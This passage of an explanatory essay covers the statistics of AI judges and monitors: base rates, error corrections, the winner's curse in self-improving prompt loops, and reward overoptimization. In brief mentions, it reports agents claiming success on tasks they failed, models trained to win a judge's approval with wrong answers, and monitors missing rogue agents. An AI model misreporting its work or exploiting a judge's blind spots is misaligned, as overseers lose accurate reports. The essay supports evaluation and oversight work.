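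Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. That makes 585 flagged outputs, or 5.85% of the total, and only about 15% of them are real failures.

Someone who assumes that a flagged case is a failure neglects the base rate, as people do in puzzles about medical tests. This can happen even when the judge is unbiased, because the mistake is in how the person interprets the verdict.

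The table applies the same judge to different base rates.

| Outputs that are failures | Outputs flagged | Flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

A developer who tests the judge on a set that is half failures will therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing between judges by sensitivity and specificity, since neither depends on the share of failures in the test set. That is good advice for choosing a judge, but someone acting on a flag also needs to know how common failures are where the judge is used.

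The flags are still useful. A person who reviews all 585 flagged outputs finds about one failure in every six or seven, compared with one in every hundred among outputs picked at random. Among the outputs without a flag, about one in a thousand is a failure.

### Flags in published tests

In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue AI agents, a language model judge flagged 95.4% of rogue cases and 5.6% of the others. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, and 60% of the judge's flags were correct. If only 1% of cases were rogue, about 15% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. A simpler detector flagged 86% of rogue cases but also 78% of the others. Only 8.9% of its flags were correct, barely above the 8.1% share of rogue cases in the test set, so a flag from it was hardly any evidence that a case was rogue.

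*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, sets a minimum standard for a useful monitor. The monitor must miss at most 25% of the bad cases, and at least 70% of its flags must be correct when 8% of cases are bad. A monitor that misses 25% can meet this standard only if it wrongly flags no more than 2.8% of the cases that aren't bad. If 1% of cases were bad, only about a fifth of the flags from a monitor with those error rates would be correct.

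False alarms can also have a pattern. For *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person checked a judge's verdicts on whether 300 generated texts attributed a sensitive diagnosis to a patient. The judge caught every text that did, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. In 15 of those 19, it cited only symptoms as evidence. The judge may have treated symptoms that fit a diagnosis as if they were the diagnosis, much as people did with the sketch of Tom W.

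Errors like these spread when developers use a judge's verdicts as the answer key for another system. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated a perfect diagnostic model for a disease that 10% of patients have. When the labels came from a language model with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, the diagnostic model appeared to catch only about 53% of cases. For every 10 real cases, the labels contained 9 false ones, which the diagnostic model correctly rejected but which were counted as misses. If the judge in the 1% example supplied the labels, a perfect monitor would appear to catch 15% of failures.

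When people have limited time to review, how well a monitor ranks likely failures can matter more than its verdict on each run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using monitors to rank an agent's runs for review, because precision (the share of flags that are correct) stays low when failures are rare. Simpler methods can sometimes do this better than language models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported success on tasks they had failed, and found that simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many of these cases as the best AI judge for the same amount of human review.

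### Recovering the true failure rate

A judge's flags come from the failures it catches and the acceptable outputs it wrongly flags:

flag rate = failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the failure rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

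In the example, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for AI judges. It shows that the uncorrected failure rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when the true rate is above it. For the judge in the example, that point is 33%, where misses and false alarms cancel out. The point depends only on the judge's errors, and the reported rate is pulled towards it. The reported rate also understates changes, since a doubling of the true failure rate from 1% to 2% raises the flag rate only from 5.85% to 6.7%.

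Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags acceptable outputs as often as failures. When J is 0, the flag rate does not depend on the failure rate, so no formula can recover the failure rate from it. When J is just above 0, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the flag rate. With a J of 0.1, a 1-point error in the flag rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

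When failures are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate, even if J is high. In the example, a developer who assumes a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% gets a failure rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true one, and a developer who assumes 6% gets a negative rate.

### False alarms and misses

When failures are rare, false alarms cause most of the error, because there are so many acceptable outputs to flag by mistake. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Every day, a language model labels a random sample weighted towards popular and risky content, and the calculation then corrects for the weighting.

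Suppose that 0.1% of views go to such content and the model's sensitivity is 90%. With no false alarms, the measured rate would be 0.09%, which is 10% too low. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise it to 0.19%, which is 90% too high. Dobi and colleagues therefore adjust their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays high enough. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until they have rerun the labels and experts have checked the items that affect the estimate most.

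Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and, as a rule of thumb, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. This rule is sensible but hard to apply when violations are very rare. If the measured rate is 0.19%, people would have to check about 16,000 acceptable items and find no false alarms to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.019%. However, Dobi and colleagues report that the false alarms are usually borderline material, so an inflated rate may still reflect content users would dislike.

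### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People check a random sample of outputs, measure the gap between the judge's flag rate and the true failure rate in that sample, and subtract it from the judge's flag rate for all outputs. If the judge flags 6% of the sample and 1.2% of the sample are failures, the gap is 4.8 percentage points. An overall flag rate of 5.85% then gives an estimated failure rate of 1.05%.

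A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the 1% example, the best λ is about 0.15. This is the difference between the chance of failure with a flag (15%) and without one (0.1%), so PPI++ discounts the judge's flags about as much as Bayes' rule does.

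Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The table applies their variance formulas and those of Lee and colleagues to the 1% example, assuming that people check 500 random outputs and the judge labels an unlimited number.

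| Method | Typical error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.15 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.98 points |
| PPI++ | 0.42 points |

Adding the judge makes the estimate worse than ignoring it with two of the three methods, and barely helps with PPI++. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the human labels alone. If 1% of outputs are failures and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 99%. The condition is much easier to meet when the true rate is near 50%, but none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, whatever the true rate. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

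#### When the sample contains extra failures

A random sample of 500 outputs would contain only about five failures, so developers may prefer to check a set with many more. But prediction-powered inference would then give a wrong estimate. If half of the checked set are failures, the judge in the example flags 47.5% of it, which is 2.5 points below the true share. The method would then add 2.5 points to the overall flag rate and estimate a failure rate of 8.35%, when the true rate is 1%.

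The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 1%, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix of failures and acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations where the checked set and the test data had different true rates. But the correction requires failures in both sets to be equally easy for the judge to catch. If those in the checked set were more obvious, the judge's sensitivity would look too high.

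If the aim is a precise estimate, it is also better to check more acceptable outputs than extra failures, because the false-alarm rate matters most. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the human labels, people would label about 11 acceptable outputs for each failure in the example.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for cases with few human labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, allowing only error rates that are plausible given the labels. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately. These gains are too small to replace a good set of human labels.

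### One calibration set for several models

A developer can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every model only if the judge's error rates are the same on every model's outputs. Suppose that two models both fail 1% of the time, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% for the first and 6% for the second. If the developer corrects both results using the error rates measured on the first model, the estimated failure rates are 1% and 2.2%, so the second model wrongly appears to fail about twice as often.

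*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger errors when comparing the accuracy of two models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions. The table shows each method's estimate of this difference with each of two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
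|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Shared calibration increased the error in an already wrong estimate, and its confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have wrongly concluded with confidence that Qwen was better. Both judges were far worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate calibration avoided this false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated it at about three times its true size.

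The warning signs were less clear on the mathematics questions. The two models were practically equal, and the difference in J between them was small enough to be due to chance, but shared calibration still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler advises reporting J separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. These tests measured accuracy, not rare failures, but developers face the same problem when they check whether a new version of a model fails less often than the old one.

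### A gate that reported no defects

A system that raises few false alarms can make the opposite error and miss most failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it had passed. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged nothing.

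The judge was only part of the problem. Nobody had connected its scores to the gate, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all of them. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about problems with the cart or with confirming an order under brand voice.

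Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge more categories and connecting them to the gate, but that might replace misses with false alarms. Two people independently read 80 of the test conversations and found defects in 15 and 9, with 8 in common, for a combined total of 16 (20%). The judge had noted suspected bugs in 57% of conversations. If the two sets are comparable, either most of the judge's notes were false alarms or both people missed most of the defects. Zhang and colleagues stress that careful reviewers miss things. But the second reader found defects in only one conversation where the first had not, which suggests that the two did not miss many, unless some defects were hard for both to see.

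#### What a reported 10% would mean

To show how misleading such a gate can be, Zhang and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of conversations. They assumed a sensitivity of 18–22%, based on the share of problems the real gate had caught, and a specificity of 95–100%. The true rate would then be between 29% and 56%:

- (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 0.29
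- (0.10 + 1 − 1) ÷ (0.18 + 1 − 1) ≈ 0.56

Zhang and colleagues call this range an illustration because they did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure counts recurring problems instead of individual conversations. If specificity were 90%, false alarms alone would explain the 10%, and the estimated true rate would be zero.

#### What a reported zero would mean

The correction does not help when the reported rate is zero, because it then gives zero or a negative number whatever the sensitivity is. How much a zero shows depends on what share of failures the judge would have caught. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% flags none of 100 conversations, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. With a sensitivity of 20%, it could be as high as 15%. If the sensitivity is zero, any failure rate is possible. The coffee brand's gate had a sensitivity close to zero, since it could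 not react to most kinds of defect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero sets no limit on the true rate without independent human data, which is right when nobody has measured the sensitivity.

### Do judges adjust when failures are rare?

So far the judge's error rates have been fixed, and the person reading the verdict has had to allow for the base rate, but the judge could also allow for it. Suppose a judge would give an output a 90% chance of being a failure if half of all outputs were failures. If only 1% are failures, Bayes' rule lowers this chance to about 8%, and a judge that flags anything above 50% should no longer flag that output.

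No published experiment seems to have changed the true failure rate, or told an AI judge what it is, and then checked the judge's verdicts against Bayes' rule. Models from 2026 apply the rule almost perfectly when a textbook problem states every rate. But a judge has to work out the strength of the evidence from the output it is judging, and usually nobody tells it the base rate.

The closest experiment, in *Represented but misread*, asked small open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds that an AI wrote any given text by 16. Base models changed their odds by less than this, as described earlier, but most post-trained models changed theirs by more, giving the stated share too much weight. Their verdicts may still have changed little,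 because a verdict changes only when the probability crosses 50%, and without a stated share the models often gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The experiment also did not test rare failures, since the lowest stated share was 20% and the models judged authorship.

Other evidence suggests that safety judges may not respond enough to added context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges more context about the samples, and most judges kept the same verdict on a large majority of them. They changed their verdicts more often on samples with unusual words, about which they probably had less prior information. However, the added context was not a base rate, so the result does not show how judges would respond to one.

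Telling a judge that failures are rare would also change its error rates. A judge that responded correctly would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures, so a developer would have to remeasure its sensitivity and specificity with the new prompt. If the judge reports a probability that already accounts for the base rate, a reader who adjusts it again will count the base rate twice and dismiss real failures.

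## What happens when a system keeps whatever its judge scores highest?

The winner is usually worse than its score suggests, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky as well as good. In one set of experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that did best on 16 test items. Their final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. Shrinking scores towards their average makes the reported figure more accurate, but often leaves the choice unchanged. It also can't correct a judge's consistent mistakes, and selection favours the answers that benefit from them.

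### Why the winner disappoints

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to a question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers choose the same way when they keep the best of several prompts or model versions.

Suppose every score equals the answer's quality plus an error that averages zero. The highest score is then too high on average, because picking it favours answers with positive errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook example in which every option has a true value of 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages about 0.85, and the highest of 30 averages about 2.

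Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options, such as investments. They recommend applying Bayes' rule to the estimates before comparing them. This lowers the high estimates, just as the shrinkage formula lowers high test scores.

### The size of the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how large the effect should be. Each candidate's score combines its true quality with a random error of its own. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it. The shrinkage formula gives the part of this lead that is real. For four candidates:

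apparent lead = 1.03 × spread of the scores

true lead = reliability × apparent lead

Suppose a judge scores four candidates, and the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and a reliability of 0.25. The winner appears to be 6.2 points better than the average candidate but is actually 1.5 points better, and the other 4.6 points are luck. With 16 candidates, the apparent lead is 10.6 points and the true lead is 2.7. Quadrupling the number of candidates therefore adds 1.1 points of quality and 3.3 points of luck.

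Selection is still worthwhile in this example. True quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, so a perfect judge choosing among four candidates would gain 3.1 points on average. The noisy judge gains half as much. In general, a noisy judge's gain is the perfect judge's gain multiplied by the correlation between scores and true quality, which equals the square root of the reliability.

When candidates compete to replace a current version, their measured gains also share an error. If the current version scored low on the test items by chance, every candidate's gain over it looks too large. This error doesn't change which candidate ranks first, and it averages zero on fresh items.

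The bias is worse if most proposed changes are harmful and the system accepts only those that look like improvements. Suppose a change would lower accuracy by 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages about 7.6 points, so the system records an average gain of about 2.6 points when accuracy has fallen by 5.

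### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the theory on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The system scored these on a selection set, which it reused in every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version, a rule called greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items that the system never used for selection. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer expected (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

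The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4–39% of new versions were better than the one they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. With 16 items in the selection set, between 1% and 51% of the winner's apparent lead was real. Across nine model-task combinations and several selection-set sizes, the formula's estimate of the real share was off by an average of 6 percentage points.

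For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each loop eight times. The table shows the average results in percentage points. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
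| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

A larger selection set made the final score more accurate in every case, but it clearly produced better instructions only on TREC. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items appeared to improve by 12.5 points, while their real accuracy hardly changed.

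The formula describes a single choice made on fresh items, and it fits the first round best. For changes accepted in that round with 16 items, measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0, although predictions for individual tasks were off by several points. Reusing the items then made the error grow. Measured gains over the starting instruction were too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the second half of the run.

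More recent tools have the same problem. GEPA improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures. When it worked on instructions for Qwen3.5-4B with 16 validation items, the apparent gain on Banking77 was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts, the apparent further gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. The apparent gains come from the scores GEPA uses to choose prompts, whereas GEPA's developers reported their own results on separate test sets.

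#### What carries over to AI judges

This study used a fixed rule, not an AI judge, to mark each answer right or wrong, and the error came from which items happened to be in a small test set. The arithmetic still applies to any part of a judge's error that varies independently between candidates. A judge's general harshness doesn't affect which candidate is chosen, because it lowers every score equally.

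Adding test items reduces the effect of luck in a small set, but having one judge score the same work repeatedly doesn't remove the errors it makes every time, as with the Brazilian essays.

A developer who estimates reliability by running the judge twice will therefore overestimate it. A judge that returns the same scores every time would seem to have a reliability of 1 and need no shrinkage, even if its judgement were poor.

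### When shrinkage changes the decision

Shrinking all candidates' scores towards the same average doesn't change their order if the scores are equally reliable. The system still picks the same winner, but reports a score closer to the average.

The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the average is 60. One answer has a score of 90 with a reliability of 0.3, and another has 80 with a reliability of 0.8. The shrunken scores are:

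60 + 0.3 × 30 = 69

60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76

The second answer is the better choice, although its raw score is 10 points lower. Differences like this arise when a system scores one candidate once and another ten times, or when a judge finds some kinds of answer harder to assess.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. The estimate on one box is 50, which is exact. The estimates on the other nine are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest estimate gets five fewer coins than the reliable box holds.

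Adjusting equally reliable scores can also reverse their ranking if the candidates come from groups with different averages. Suppose one model's answers average 50, another's average 70, and all scores have a reliability of 0.5. An 84 from the weaker model shrinks to 67, and a 76 from the stronger one shrinks to 73. As with a student who belongs to several groups, the correct ranking depends on which average is the right one to use.

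#### Accepting or rejecting

Shrinkage matters more when a score has to pass a threshold, because it can change whether a single candidate passes. If answers average 60 and the system should accept those with an expected quality above 75, a score with a reliability of 0.5 has to exceed 90. At a reliability of 0.3 it would have to exceed 110, so on a 100-point scale no answer should pass on the judge's score alone. If answers average 80, however, a score of 72 with a reliability of 0.5 shrinks toward the average, to 76, and should pass.

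Hu and Tang give the rule for accepting a change to a system. If the candidates' errors are independent, the apparent gain should exceed:

threshold = −(average effect of a proposal) × (variance of the errors ÷ variance of the true effects)

Suppose proposals lower accuracy by 4 points on average and the reliability is 0.25, so the errors have three times the variance of the true effects. The threshold for accepting a proposal is then a measured gain of 4 × 3 = 12 points. If proposals have no effect on average, the threshold is zero, and greedy acceptance is the best rule for that decision. A significance test uses the same threshold in both cases. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, a one-sided 5% test requires a gain of about 8.5 points, which is too lenient in the first case and too strict in the second.

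#### Why better rules did not help

Calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, but none of the rules that Hu and Tang tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule based on this reasoning ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule that chose the winner on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Either gap could be due to chance. A standard significance test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. It accepted only two changes in eight runs of the smaller model, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance, and so missed many real improvements.

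One possible explanation is that reusing the test items already makes greedy acceptance strict. If luck added 10 points to the current version's score on those 16 items, a new version without that luck must be more than 10 points better to replace it. Adding another threshold would then block more good changes. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't isolate it from other causes.

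The calibrated rule also needs an estimate of how harmful the average proposal is, which Hu and Tang took from pilot runs. On GSM8K, where they had only one pilot run, the rule ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance, so correcting a score with the wrong average and reliability can be worse than not correcting it.

### Choosing among answers to one question

A judge can agree well with reference scores overall and still be poor at picking the best answer to a given question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

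The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its picks captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice.

The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get better answers than others, whoever writes them. GPT-5 and the reference could agree on which prompts these are, but that agreement doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Based on these figures, agreement about which answer to a prompt is better contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

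When GPT-5 scored two answers to the same prompt differently, the difference was too large as a prediction of the difference in their reference scores. Landesberg reports that GPT-5's differences rose by only 0.18 points for each point of difference in the reference scores, which looks like strong compression. With a correlation of 0.27, the slope for predicting reference differences from GPT-5's differences is 0.27² ÷ 0.18, or about 0.4, so a 10-point lead in GPT-5's scores predicted a lead of about 4 points in the reference scores. The essay scores in an earlier section were also both compressed and too extreme as predictions.

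Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the formula for the winner's true lead predicts, so the correlation within a prompt is a good first estimate of what selection will achieve. The ranking of judges can also depend on which correlation is used. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1 mini but a lower one within prompts.

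Easy test sets hide the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing between good answers. Calibration that changed the spacing between scores but kept their order raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average, but it left their choices practically unchanged because the same answer still scored highest.

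#### Ties

Much of the failure came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs of similar answers. Asking it directly which of two answers was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Where the scores had tied but the reference rated one answer higher, the direct comparison matched the reference 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently distinguish some answers that it had scored the same.

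Comparing every pair among four answers was less successful. It lowered GPT-4.1 mini's share from 26% to 12% in a test with 100 prompts, and GPT-5's from 80% to 69% in a test with 40. These samples are small, but the results are a reason to test the exact procedure a system will use.

Finer scores can be more useful for training even when they are no more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on answers to medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge supplying the reward. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts and led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they did not consistently match the reference verdicts better.

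### Errors that selection seeks out

The winner's curse is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this case regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Choosing by an imperfect measure selects for both the goal and the difference between the measure and the goal. They argue that this happens with any imperfect measure.

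The harm from regressional Goodhart is limited, though. In the example with a reliability of 0.25, each extra point of score still brings a quarter of a point of quality on average, so a higher score is still better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it.

Other forms of Goodhart's law can make the highest-scoring answer worse than an ordinary one. In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high scores picks out unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure.

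Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that more selection can reduce quality. They trained reward models, which score answers in place of people, to imitate a larger reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They then picked the best of up to 60,000 answers by the imitators' scores. As the number of answers (N) grew, the true score of the winner first rose and then fell, following this curve:

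true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Choosing the highest-scoring answer from 4 gives a d of 0.8, from 1,000 gives 2.4, and from 60,000 gives 3.2. If the true score peaked at d = 2.4, choosing from more answers would improve the results only up to about 1,000. Reward models trained on more data led to higher true scores and less harm from selection.

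Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that the kind of random error in the shrinkage formula cannot produce such a fall. The errors must have had a different distribution or been systematic.

The distribution of a judge's errors matters most at the extremes. If errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects both quality and luck. If huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the very highest scores come mostly from those errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the distribution of large errors determines whether optimizing a measure further is useless or harmful. A single reliability figure may therefore be wrong for the highest scores, because a score of 95 can need much more shrinkage than a score of 80.

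#### Persuasive mistakes

Systematic errors are a problem even if they are rare. Suppose one answer in 20 contains a persuasive mistake that always makes the judge score the answer 20 points too high. The chance that at least one answer contains the mistake is 19% among four answers and 87% among 40. If 20 extra points are usually enough to win, choosing from more answers makes a bad winner more likely. Scoring the answers again or shrinking all the scores by the same factor would leave the bad answer in first place.

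*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes the same point about programs that improve themselves using a judge's scores. These programs tend to exploit the cases the judge gets wrong, because points are easiest to gain there. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model to win the approval of a judge that had no answer key raised the model's approval rate but not its accuracy. The model's wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families. Best-of-N selection produced the same problem without any training. Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging.

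Selection by an AI judge can still work well. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it improved answers to medical and scientific questions. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that with a reasonably good model and reward model, properly tuned best-of-N selection is as good as any method at achieving a high win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a competing one. A disastrous answer lowers the win rate no more than a slightly inferior one does, so this result is less reassuring where a few bad selections could do great harm.

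### Measuring the winner again

Measuring a winning candidate again removes the luck that helped it win, because the new errors are independent of the old ones. Hu and Tang compared fresh measurement with shrinkage in 151 runs that used 16 selection items. The table shows how far each estimate of the total gain was from the real gain, in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | Average bias | Typical error |
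|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own score, shrunk | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed almost all of the average bias without extra tests, but its errors for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It corrected each winner's lead over the other candidates in its round, but could not correct for the luck that all the candidates shared on the reused items.

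Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used to choose between candidates. This check had a typical error of 5.7 points, almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2, so a single check can't show whether a particular run made a small improvement. A small fresh set can also be less accurate than a large selection set. In loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own score had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for 64 fresh items.

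The fresh items give an unbiased score only if they play no part in the choice. If a developer rejects a winner because it scores poorly on them and tries the next candidate, the fresh items become part of the selection, and the next good score on them is again likely to be too high.

A fresh score from an AI judge still contains the judge's consistent errors, such as overrating long or confident answers. Finding these errors requires a different kind of check, such as human marks or a test with known answers. The check should cover the top-scoring answers, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be wrong about these.

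## Do debate and panels of AI judges remove the error?

Debate and panels remove only part of the error. In two experiments, debate made human judges more accurate, but they remained overconfident. Its effect on AI judges varies with the model and the task. A panel averages out the errors its members make independently, but not the errors they share. AI judges share so many errors that nine of them can give about as much information as two independent judges. No experiment has yet tracked an AI prediction that discounts extreme evidence too little through a judge to a final decision.

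### How debate and consultancy work

A typical debate experiment has four steps:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, picks one and states a confidence.
2. The experimenter assigns one answer to each of two AI debaters.
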